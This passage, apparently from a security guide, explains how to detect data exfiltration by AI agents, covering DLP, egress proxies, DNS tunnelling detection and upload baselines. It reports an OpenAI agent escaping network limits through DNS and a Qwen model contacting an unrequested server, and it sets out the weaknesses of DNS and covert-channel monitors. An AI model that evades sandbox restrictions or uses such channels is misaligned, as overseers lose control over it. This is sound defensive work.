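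False alarms are rare but possible. An agent asked to tidy up a folder may read the planted token and include it in its conversation, which then goes to the model API. Backup software may copy the token to another server. The organisation should treat a token at the model gateway as a reason to check what the agent was doing, and a token on its way to any other outside host as a probable theft. The absence of an alert doesn't rule out theft, since a thief may take only the real secrets or wait months before trying any of them.

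### Data that has changed form

Exact matching needs the data to leave in roughly the form in which the organisation stores it, but language models routinely rewrite text. Suppose a record says that Maria Lopez, customer 4417, received a refund of €310 on 12 March after a hospital stay. If an agent writes that "a customer who had been in hospital got about 300 euros back in the spring", no field matches, but the sentence still reveals private information. A longer summary could reveal much more. Tracking the data through the agent doesn't solve this. Metere (2026) observes in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that models transform the data in their context in ways that tracking tools can't follow.

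Keys and passwords are different because a thief needs every character. Paraphrasing them would make them useless, but an encoding such as base64, which rewrites data using a fixed set of characters, changes how they look without losing any information. Programs constantly use base64 for harmless purposes, so a rule can't block all of it. The scanner has to decode the data and then search the result for secrets.

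Pipelock, an open-source proxy by the developer Joshua Waldrep, combines these measures. The agent holds the secrets but has no direct network access, while the proxy has network access but no secrets. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* lists 11 checks on each request, apparently counting the two randomness checks separately:

1. Does the address use a permitted scheme, such as HTTPS?
2. Does it contain line breaks that could smuggle in an extra instruction to the server?
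3. Does its path try to climb out of the folder it should stay in?
4. Is the domain on a blocklist?
5. Does the request contain a known kind of secret?
6. Does the path look like random characters, as an encoded secret would?
7. Does the subdomain look like random characters?
8. Is the request trying to reach an internal machine?
9. Has the agent sent too many requests?
10. Is the address too long?
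11. Has the agent sent more data to this domain than its budget allows?

Pipelock searches for secrets using 48 patterns, with checksums for four kinds of number or key, and decodes several common encodings before it compares anything. It sensibly runs this search before looking up the host name. A proxy usually needs that lookup to find out whether the name leads to an internal machine, but the lookup itself could carry a secret out.

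The last few checks limit how much data can leak unrecognised. A limit of 200 characters per address would force someone stealing a megabyte through addresses to make at least 5,000 requests, and the rate limit should then stop them. But a 40-character API key would fit in a single request. Help Net Security lists randomness checks for the path and subdomain but not the body of the request, so a small enough encrypted file sent to a permitted host might get through.

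Pipelock blocks a request when a check times out or when it can't read compressed content. This is the safer default, but users will probably complain about blocked attachments. Help Net Security describes Pipelock's features but gives no test results, so a buyer would have to measure the detection and false-positive rates.

### Checking for hidden content

A message can also carry hidden data while looking harmless and matching no pattern. Metere's monitor checks for this inside the agent's software, before TLS encrypts the message. It rewrites outgoing text into a standard form that reads the same, estimates how much hidden data the original could have held, and subtracts the estimate from the destination's allowance.

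Metere tested it by hiding random secrets in messages and trying to recover them after the monitor had processed the text. He measured the result as:

capacity reduction = 1 − I(X;Y)

Here X is a hidden bit, Y is the bit the receiver recovers, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much Y reveals about X. If the receiver recovers every bit, I(X;Y) is 1 and the reduction is 0%. If the receiver can only guess, the reduction is 100%.

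Metere reports that the monitor flagged all nine ways of hiding data in text, in each of 20 tests per method. With its default settings, it still let the full secret through for four of the nine, because it only logs those methods until somebody turns on enforcement. Metere gives an average reduction of 60.2% by default and 100% with full enforcement. The 60.2% is hard to check, because the nine default figures average 55.6%, and he says his average covers eleven channels but lists only ten.

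A score of 20 out of 20 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%. More importantly, Metere wrote both the monitor and the hiding programs, so the results show only that the monitor works against methods its designer had in mind. His company, Enclawed, also sells the product.

The paper doesn't measure false alarms on harmless traffic. Metere claims "zero false positives" at installation because the steps that rewrite text from the first day are designed to leave its visible meaning unchanged. He acknowledges that full enforcement can alter or block legitimate messages, such as long blocks of code, and that the monitor may mistake an ordinary attachment for hidden data. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can estimate what share of the alerts would be true. The monitor also wouldn't have helped against the LiteLLM malware, which opened its own connection instead of sending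 a message through the agent.

### How often DLP blocks a leak in practice

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals for *DLP in the AI Era* (2026). The results suggest that DLP tools often detect leaks too late to prevent them. Among respondents whose organisations had lost data, 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* presents this as 16% of all reported detections, which is a broader claim. It adds that just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had gone.

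The 16% probably understates how often DLP works. People tend to remember an incident as significant because data got out, so they are less likely to describe a leak that DLP stopped. But respondents also can't report losses they never discovered. The answers are self-reported, and the survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a competing kind of DLP and calls the rule-based approach "broken" in an advertisement on the report's page.

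Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools. The illustrative organisation could produce one for its agents from the model gateway's log, if the gateway records which rules each request matched. To cover staff who paste customer records into a chatbot on their laptops, it would need decrypted traffic or monitoring software in the browser.

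## Detecting data carried in DNS queries

Data can leave in a DNS query as well as in a web request. A machine with no route to the web can leak data this way if its resolver looks up external domain names.

### How a lookup carries data out

Whoever registers a domain chooses the server that answers queries for all the names under it. That server receives the full name in each query, so the name itself can carry data (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017, *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*).

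A compromised component on an agent's machine can send out a customer's surname and number by looking up `lopez-4417.collector.example`. The organisation's resolver has no stored answer, so it forwards the name to the server for `collector.example`, where the domain's owner can read it. The agent's machine contacts only the resolver, and the firewall records the resolver contacting a DNS server, which is routine traffic. The server's answer can also carry instructions back.

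The protocol limits how much fits in one query. A label, the text between two dots, can have up to 63 characters, and the whole name up to 255, according to Ahmed, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues, in *Monitoring Enterprise DNS Queries for Detecting Data Exfiltration from Internal Hosts*. The domain and the dots take up some of that. If 230 characters remain and each carries 5 bits of data, the capacity is:

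230 × 5 = 1,150 bits, or about 143 bytes per query

A one-megabyte file would therefore need about 7,000 queries, a 60,000-byte scanned letter about 420, and a 40-character API key only one. A program can send many queries quickly. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, one that tunnels data through DNS sent a file of 1,000 credit card records in about eight seconds.

### What to look for in the queries

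Five features help to separate leaks from ordinary lookups, but each also has harmless lookalikes.

| Feature | Why a leak changes it | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Query length | Longer names carry more data | Antivirus lookups |
| Distinct subdomains per domain | The resolver may answer a repeated name from memory, so each piece of data needs a new name | Antivirus lookups; content networks with many generated names |
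| Query rate | A file needs hundreds or thousands of queries | Popular websites; mail servers checking senders |
| Rare record types | Text records, for example, can hold longer answers than address records | Mail servers reading a domain's published policies |
| Character entropy | Encoded or encrypted data looks random | Names that software generates |

Query length is probably the easiest feature to use. In a week of traffic from two organisations, Ahmed and colleagues found that more than 99% of queries had fewer than 80 characters, and only about 0.3% had more than 100.

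Many of the long names came from security products. To check a file or an address, an antivirus program can put a code for that item in a DNS query and get the result in the reply. In one week, machines at one of the organisations sent 1.9 million queries for names under `mcafee.com`, with an average length of 84 characters. These queries do carry data out through DNS, but they come from software the organisation installed. A defender should list the domains that its own security products use before turning on any alerts.

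### Why an entropy threshold depends on length

Entropy measures how varied and evenly distributed the characters in a name are. The formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a character's share of the name, and the sum runs over all distinct characters. The entropy of `www.google.com` is 2.84 bits.

Entropy is highest when no character repeats. In a 16-character label, each character then has a share of 1/16:

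H = −16 × (1/16) × log₂(1/16) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits

An alert for labels above 4 bits of entropy could never fire on a 16-character label, however random it was. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A random 16-character label drawn from 32 possible characters averages about 3.6 bits, while the harmless label `customer-records` has 3.2. A threshold of 3.5 would separate these two, but it would also flag many long harmless names, because longer names can contain a greater variety of characters. The defender should compare each name with harmless names of similar length.

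The encoding also limits a label's entropy. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 characters, so the entropy of a hexadecimal label can't exceed 4 bits, however long the label is. Among the examples that Ahmed and colleagues list, four known malicious names have entropies between 3.92 and 4.86 bits, while a harmless name belonging to Google has 5.27. Entropy is therefore useful only in combination with other features.

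### Judging each query on its own

Ahmed and colleagues built a detector that classifies each query from its name alone, using eight features that include length, entropy, and the number of digits and capital letters. They collected 14 days of traffic in 2018 from a university and a government research institute.

The detector uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value. An unusual name tends to end up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. The training data consisted of four days of queries to the 10,000 most reputable domains in a public ranking, plus one antivirus domain, and included no malicious examples.

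The researchers then generated 1.4 million queries carrying credit card records. The detector caught 95.07% of them with the institute's model and 98.49% with the university's. These rates are probably slightly high, because the researchers had used the same queries to tune the algorithm's settings. They also tested 2.2 million queries from a second tool, which they had not used for tuning. The institute's model missed only 1,837 of these, and the university's missed 275. This test was easier because the queried names were long, averaging 207 characters. The names that the university's model missed had 34 to 42 characters, which is often long enough to carry a password.

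Training the isolation forest on harmless traffic alone was an advantage. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on harmless queries and queries from the first tool. It recognised only about 0.1% of the second tool's queries before tuning and 54.8% after. It also missed 13 of 17 queries from real malware, all of which the isolation forest caught.

False alarms are the main problem. APNIC's *Real time detection of DNS exfiltration* (2019), Ahmed's summary of an earlier version, reports 98% accuracy, but only for harmless queries to well-known domains. In the longer study, the detector flagged about 1% of such queries once the researchers had exempted trusted domains. For all other domains, it flagged 12.5% of queries at the institute and 18.3% at the university, but nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct.

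A few domains caused more than 80% of the alerts, so an analyst could review them by domain. One domain received about 17,400 queries a day from four of the institute's machines, nearly all for text records. The researchers call this a clear sign of tunnelling but couldn't confirm that the domain belonged to malware.

The sensors were at the edge of each network, so five of the 12 addresses that looked up another suspicious domain at the institute belonged to its own resolvers rather than to the computers that made the original queries. Running the detector on the resolvers' logs would avoid this problem.

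### Judging a domain over several hours

Nadler and colleagues instead look at all the queries for a domain together. Every hour, their method takes the last six hours of queries, groups them by registered domain and calculates six features for each group. These include the number of distinct names, the share of queries for ordinary address records, and how much of each subdomain consists of an English word. The method calculates entropy from all of a domain's names joined into one string, because a short label's length limits its entropy. An isolation forest then scores each domain, and the resolver can refuse further queries for any domain that scores too high.

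They tested this on a week of logs from resolvers run by Akamai, a content delivery company. The resolvers served at least 100,000 people and handled up to 47 million queries an hour. The researchers added traffic from two tunnelling programs and two simulated pieces of malware to the logs. The malware included FrameworkPOS, which thieves used in 2014 to steal details of 56 million payment cards from the retailer Home Depot.

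Nadler and colleagues' method detected all four, including both pieces of malware within the first hour. Two earlier methods detected the tunnelling programs but neither piece of malware. In six days, it wrongly flagged 18 domains, 12 of which belonged to security products. After two days of use, it flagged at most one new harmless domain a day. Eighteen domains in six days is few enough to review, but these error rates count domains, so they aren't comparable with Ahmed's, which count individual queries.

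The evidence on slow leaks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The simulated card theft sent about three queries a second, or roughly 65,000 in six hours, and the other malware sent about 14,400. The method ignores any domain with fewer than ten distinct subdomains in the six-hour window, so a compromised component could send nine queries every six hours, or about 5,100 bytes a day, without the method examining the domain. Sending the scanned letter at that rate would take 12 days. The study doesn't test domains just above the ten-subdomain minimum.

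Blocking a whole domain works only if the domain has no legitimate use. Nadler and colleagues found that the malware known at the time used domains registered for exfiltration. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread the data over several domains or take over a legitimate one.

Later research has focused on speed and on unfamiliar tools. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) argues that offline methods let a lot of data leave before anyone notices, and proposes a real-time alternative. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) uses a kind of hash that gives similar inputs similar codes, which helps match traffic to known malware. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025) lists three problems that are still unsolved: detecting previously unseen tools, working in real time on busy networks, and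 identifying the tool responsible.

Even a correct alert may not indicate theft. Akamai, which sells a detection service, says the vast majority of the DNS exfiltration it finds comes from penetration tests, in which a customer pays somebody to attack its systems. An analyst should keep the domain blocked while checking whether a test is under way.

### The PyTorch compromise of December 2022

The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, publish unfinished "nightly" versions for people who want the latest changes. From 25 to 30 December 2022, anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip, the standard Python installer, could receive a malicious package called `torchtriton`. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* explains that PyTorch had its own package of that name, but pip gave priority to the one somebody had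 uploaded to the public registry.

According to Bitdefender, the package collected user names, environment variables (which often contain API keys), the folder containing the user's SSH login keys, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out in encrypted DNS queries for names under a single domain. Even at an average of only 1,000 bytes each, 1,000 files alone would have required about 7,000 queries, enough to stand out in any log that recorded them.

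However, the package bypassed the organisation's resolver and sent its queries to another DNS server, so the resolver's log would have had no record of them. A firewall that let only the organisation's resolver send DNS queries to the outside would have blocked the transfer and logged the attempt. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) notes that filters that read ordinary DNS traffic can't read queries sent over HTTPS. The allowlist therefore has to block those queries.

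PyTorch announced the compromise on 30 December and began renaming and removing the dependency, according to AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities. PyTorch (2022) told affected users to uninstall both packages immediately. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Affected users couldn't verify either claim, so the safe course was to replace every key on the machine.

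### The failure of DNS filtering at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI has not reported that anyone tampered with it. The agent was supposed to find information about the author of a blog post without access to the live internet. All of its internet access except DNS went to a stored copy of the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which relays OpenAI's report.

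When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but the proxy blocked the request. The agent then found that the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet, and used it to exchange messages with the chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from the task. The same route could also have carried customer records.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was meant to stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

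OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted the environment's DNS queries to a limited list. It also abandoned training that model. For its most capable models, it paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

Commercial sandboxes have had similar gaps. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research that found a DNS route out of ChatGPT's code-execution sandbox, which couldn't make outbound requests according to its documentation. Other researchers found a DNS route out of an AWS sandbox advertised as having no outside network access. AWS then encouraged customers to run the sandbox inside a private network with a DNS firewall.

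### A resolver that answers only for permitted names

The strongest control is a resolver that checks each name against an allowlist and refuses any name not on it, without forwarding the query. Because this doesn't depend on detecting suspicious names, it blocks a short secret just as effectively as a long file. Each refusal can also serve as an alert.

A general rule to block outbound traffic doesn't, on its own, control which outside names are looked up through DNS. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for running agents on Kubernetes that blocks outbound traffic by default but lets agents query the cluster's resolver, so for DNS the rule controls only which resolver an agent can use.

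In the illustrative organisation, the resolver's list needs only internal names and perhaps the four permitted outside hosts. It should contain exact names, because if it allowed everything under `codehost.example`, the resolver would forward any text that a compromised component placed in front of that domain. The resolver should also return only the record types that the agents need.

For each refused query, the organisation should record the time, the machine, the record type and the full name. If the encoding is simple, an analyst may be able to read what the component was trying to send, although a component that gets no answer may stop after the first piece. The log needs protection because it may contain the secret. Analysts must not look up a refused name on another computer, because the lookup would deliver the data. For the same reason, security tools must not automatically look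 up the names in the log.

Even with a short, exact list, data can leave through a permitted service that looks up names on an agent's behalf. For example, if an agent adds a web link to a customer's record and the business application fetches a preview, the application's resolver will forward the host name in the link. The organisation's own resolver will never receive that query, but the organisation can ask the application's operator to turn previews off.

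Staff laptops need to reach far more sites than a short list could cover, so for these the organisation can block outside resolvers and run a detector like Nadler's on its own resolver's log. That would catch a large file being sent out, but probably not a single API key.

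## Detecting unusual and low-volume transfers

A theft can avoid every control described so far. If a compromised component encrypts a customer list and sends it to a permitted host, the allowlist lets the connection through and no content rule matches. The defender can then only compare the size, timing and destination of the transfer with a baseline.

### Building a baseline for each agent and destination

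The proxy's log contains most of the data needed for a baseline: the agent's credential, the host name, the time, and the bytes sent each way. Every night, a program can add up the bytes sent each way for each agent and destination. With 200 agents and four outside services, the illustrative organisation would get 800 sets of totals a day. After about a month, it can calculate a mean and standard deviation for each combination of agent and destination. The table gives invented figures for one support agent.

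| Destination | Sent per day | Standard deviation | Received per day | Sent ÷ received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | 44 MB | 9.8 MB | 11 MB | 4 |
| Business application | 5 MB | 1.5 MB | 20 MB | 0.25 |
| Code host | 0.8 MB | 0.4 MB | 4 MB | 0.2 |
| Package mirror | 0.2 MB | 0.1 MB | 40 MB | 0.005 |
| Total | 50 MB | about 10 MB | 75 MB | 0.67 |

If a compromised component sends out 5 MB of stolen files in a day, the agent's total uploads rise by only half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice. Measured against a separate baseline for each destination, the same transfer is easier to detect. It would double the uploads to the business application, an increase of 3.3 standard deviations, and at the package mirror the increase would be 50 standard deviations. The main place left to hide a transfer of this size is the model API, where the organisation's gateway can at least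 read the requests.

The ratio of sent to received data helps distinguish a leak from a busy day. When an agent handles twice as many tickets, its uploads and downloads both roughly double, so the ratio stays about the same. Each destination needs its own baseline ratio. People who browse the web receive far more than they send, so a rule written for staff laptops might flag any machine that sends far more than it receives. Agents do this all day because their software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at each step.

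Time of day can help identify unusual transfers by agents that work alongside people. An upload to the business application at 3 a.m. is worth checking unless a scheduled job explains it.

New destinations matter less here than on most networks because the allowlist blocks any new host. The organisation can watch for new locations within a permitted service, such as a repository the agent has never used, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to record them.

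### When the agents change

A baseline is useful only while the agent keeps doing similar work. An employee's habits change slowly, but an organisation can give 200 agents a new model or tool in an afternoon. If the new model reads 20% more text for each task, uploads to the model API rise from 44 MB to about 53 MB per agent, and all 200 baselines are out of date. A new task can change the figures even more. A support agent that starts handling photographs of damaged goods might send ten times as much data as before.

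Comparing each agent with the others on the same day filters out changes that affect the whole fleet. If most agents' uploads rise by 20% after an update and one agent's rise by 60%, that agent stands out. However, this comparison could miss a tampered package that arrived with the update, because it would affect every agent. The organisation should therefore also keep comparing each agent with its own past. It can run the new version in its test environment to estimate how much uploads should grow. If the test predicts 20% and the real increase is 35%, somebody should explain the difference before accepting the new baseline.

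A model can also invent destinations. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had only asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Cohere's test environment had no internet connection and blocked the attempt. Cohere, which sells competing models, couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

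Outside researchers favour the second explanation. They suggest that Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that stored files on Alibaba's servers, so the model learned to save files there, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics also objected that Cohere looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it fill in the address. However, UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the original attempt happened without such a prompt. One sceptic who examined Cohere's published logs was convinced that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no evidence of a backdoor.

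Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. If each connection counted as one action, the illustrative organisation's agents could attempt it as many as four times a day. The allowlist would block every attempt. On a network without an allowlist, an analyst would have to distinguish connections to invented addresses from real theft. An invented address can also be used for theft. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an attacker can register a domain that language models tend to make up and wait for them to use it.

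### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 4 of the organisation's 400,000 daily connections carry stolen data. A detector catches 90% of these and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it raises 3.6 true alerts and about 400 false ones:

precision = 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 400) = 0.9%

At ten minutes per alert, the organisation would need more than eight full-time analysts, and about one alert in 112 would be real.

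A detector that is right 99.9% of the time about harmless traffic sounds much better than this. The mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is has a name, the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to IDSs using Bayes' theorem:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

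Here I means that an event is part of an intrusion, ¬I that it isn't, and A that the detector raises an alarm. P(I|A) is the precision, P(A|I) the detection rate and P(A|¬I) the false-positive rate. The organisation's base rate, P(I), is 0.00001. Because P(¬I) is almost 1, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70% would still have a precision of 58%, so the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. For the 200 agents, too, perfect detection would raise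 the precision only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.0009% would raise it to 50%.

A detector that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.999% of the 400,000 connections. A buyer should therefore ignore a product's overall accuracy and ask for its false-positive rate on traffic like their own.

Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms if too many of them were false. He hadn't measured what share of false alarms would cause this, and his base rate was an assumption. He also doubted that any detector, even one based on rules about forbidden behaviour, could catch at least half of the intrusions with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he is slightly more hopeful, writing that the required rate is perhaps unattainable "in some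 cases".

The allowlist comes close to that rate. Even if all five of its unexplained refusals a day are harmless, false alarms amount to 0.00125% of connections. The organisation still needs a statistical detector to catch theft through a permitted destination.

That detector can be more precise if it judges the 800 daily totals, one for each pair of agent and destination, instead of 400,000 individual connections. If the four stolen transfers all went from one agent to one destination, a detector with the same error rates would produce 0.9 true alerts and 0.8 false ones a day, a precision of 53%. But adding up a day's traffic can hide a small theft, so the detector may no longer find 90% of thefts.

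Other remedies are less mathematical. A practitioner's article from O'Reilly recommends more detailed logs and more finely tuned rules. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) points out that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the IDS useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long the defender waits before responding. Waiting suits a slow leak, where more evidence arrives every day, but it would be a poor response to a possible bulk transfer of customer records.

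### Sommer and Paxson's objections

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used the machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers kept building. One reason they gave is that machine learning works best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while an anomaly detector has to find things it has never been shown. Mistakes are also more serious than in other uses of machine learning, such as film recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster.

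They added that network traffic varies enormously, that researchers had little realistic data for testing, and that an alert about unusual traffic doesn't explain what happened, a problem they called the semantic gap. They advised aiming each detector at one specific threat and understanding why it works, not just how well it scores.

Some of this has improved. Nadler and colleagues' DNS detector, for example, is designed to detect a single threat and raised few false alarms. Traffic from a fleet of similar agents should also be more regular than the mixed traffic of a university or company, at least between updates.

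Testing is still weak, as Yu and colleagues showed for classifiers of encrypted traffic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and called for researchers to analyse false positives as carefully as true ones. The semantic gap also remains, since an alert that agent 143 sent 3.3 standard deviations more than usual to the business application doesn't show whose data it sent, or why.

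### Adding up small deviations

A slow leak is hard to catch with a daily threshold. Suppose an agent normally uploads 50 MB a day with a standard deviation of 10 MB, and a compromised component adds 5 MB a day to the agent's requests to the model API. The organisation sets an alert at 80 MB, three standard deviations above the mean. A harmless day has a 0.135% chance of exceeding this, so the threshold produces a false alarm about once every 740 days. The leak raises the daily chance of an alert to 0.62%, so the first alert comes after 161 days on average, when about 800 MB has leaked.

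Most of those 161 days were slightly above average, and the threshold made no use of that. A cumulative sum does. The British statistician E. S. Page devised this method in the 1950s for checking the quality of factory output. The formula is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is how many standard deviations the day's upload was above the mean, negative if it was below. S is the running total, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance, k, each day keeps ordinary variation from building up. The organisation raises an alert when S passes a chosen alarm level.

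With k = 0.25, five days of a leak might look like this:

| Day | Upload | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 MB | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 52 MB | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 61 MB | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 47 MB | −0.3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 56 MB | 0.6 | 1.15 |

No single day comes near 80 MB, but the total is rising. The leak raises the average z by 0.5, so S grows by about 0.25 a day after the allowance is subtracted. At that pace, S would reach an alarm level of 8 in 32 days, but because it can't fall below zero, it gets there in about 29, by which time roughly 145 MB has leaked. Without a leak, S drifts down by 0.25 a day and keeps returning to zero, so false alarms are still about 740 days apart. The cumulative sum therefore detects the leak more than five times as fast as the threshold, with the same false alarm rate.

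Its advantage depends on the size of the leak. The figures below are approximate averages for the same agent.

| Leak per day | Days to an alert, daily threshold | Days to an alert, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MB | 390 | 120 |
| 5 MB | 161 | 29 |
| 10 MB | 44 | 11 |
| 20 MB | 6 | 5 |
| 40 MB | 1 | 3 |

The threshold detects sudden, large transfers faster, so the organisation should run both. Together they would produce a false alarm about once a year for each series of daily totals. At that rate, 200 agents would produce one about every two days, and 800 combinations of agent and destination would produce about two a day, which one analyst could manage.

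### Where real traffic breaks the assumptions

These calculations assume that days are independent, that daily uploads follow a normal distribution, and that the organisation knows the true mean and standard deviation. None of these assumptions fully holds for real traffic, and this degrades the cumulative sum more than the threshold because errors also accumulate in the sum.

With 30 days of data, the estimated mean has a standard error of 1.8 MB, and for about one agent in twelve it would be at least 2.5 MB too low. An estimate exactly 2.5 MB too low cancels the allowance, and the agent would set off a false alarm about every 84 days instead of every 740. A longer training period reduces the error, but agents may change before it ends.

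Daily upload volumes aren't independent, because busy days come in runs. If a supplier ships a faulty product, customers complain all week, the agents upload more than usual each day, and S climbs without any leak. Dividing each day's uploads by the number of tickets handled removes much of this effect. Separate baselines for each weekday help with regular weekly patterns, though each baseline has only a fifth as much data.

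Uploads also have extreme values more often than a normal distribution would predict. If an agent legitimately sends 200 MB in a day, its z is 15 and S jumps to at least 14.75. Even if every following day were exactly average, S would take at least 27 days to fall to 8. One solution is to limit each day's z to 3, leave very large transfers to the daily threshold, and reset S to zero once an analyst has explained an alert.

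A compromised component may also adapt to the agent's habits, adding stolen data only on quiet days so that no daily total looks unusual. The cumulative sum could still detect this, because quiet days would no longer bring S down. But it can't help if the baseline rises with the leak. Scarfone and Mell warned that a patient attacker could move the average upwards, so the organisation should stop updating an agent's baseline while its S is rising.

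### Limiting uploads to protect model weights

Whether these methods can detect a theft depends largely on the size of the stolen data. If an environment can send out no more than 10 GB a day, stealing one terabyte of model weights takes 100 days, while a 1 GB customer database takes less than two and a half hours. A 30-byte API key fits in one request.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The illustrative organisation holds none, because it uses a provider's model through an API. A developer that holds its own weights can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store them, whatever the data looks like and wherever it is going. Because the weights are so large, this limit makes them slow to copy out.

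*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the standard early reference on the theft of model weights. It describes 38 ways to steal them and defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the model.

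A year later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth leaving the secure environments that hold its weights. Most of the other new controls followed established practice, but Anthropic called this one more experimental. If monitoring detects unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the network. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

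Anthropic's description gives no figure for the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic does report that, to set the limits, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its detection and response. Any defender could get the same benefit from a similar project.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claims only that the controls would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy out its own weights and more likely that somebody would catch it. For example, employees who watch for jobs using an unusual amount of outbound bandwidth could notice the transfer. The report says that none of the company's security and monitoring measures provides very strong assurance on its own.

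The limit also protects against only some thieves. The security standard that Anthropic was applying in 2025 covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not insiders with access to the weights or state programmes that specifically target the company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that the corporate spies must include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection is fair, because the weights can be no safer than the computers they are on, and a bandwidth limit on rented machines does little to restrict the company that owns them.

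A developer that wants to set its own limit should base it on the smallest copy worth stealing. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, so the theft would take 25 days instead of 100. The limit also has to apply to the total across all routes. If ten machines had separate limits of 10 GB a day, a thief who controlled all ten could take the full terabyte in ten days.

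Normal traffic makes it harder to set a limit on outbound data. A service that sends five million replies a day, at 2,000 bytes each, uses 10 GB. If the limit covers those replies, the developer has to raise it whenever the service grows, but if it exempts them, a compromised server could try to send pieces of the weights as replies. It is better to send replies over a separate route, with its own limit based on the number of replies and their expected length. The machines that store the weights would then need very little bandwidth for anything else.

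These measures don't stop somebody from misusing the model through a stolen key. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so a limit on outbound bandwidth would not have detected the misuse.

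The illustrative organisation has a similar problem with its own API keys. A 30-byte key adds 0.000003 standard deviations to an agent's daily upload, which is too little to detect with any choice of k or alarm level. To protect its keys, the organisation has to rely on planted tokens and on a proxy that adds the keys itself.

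## Combining network monitoring with monitoring of the model

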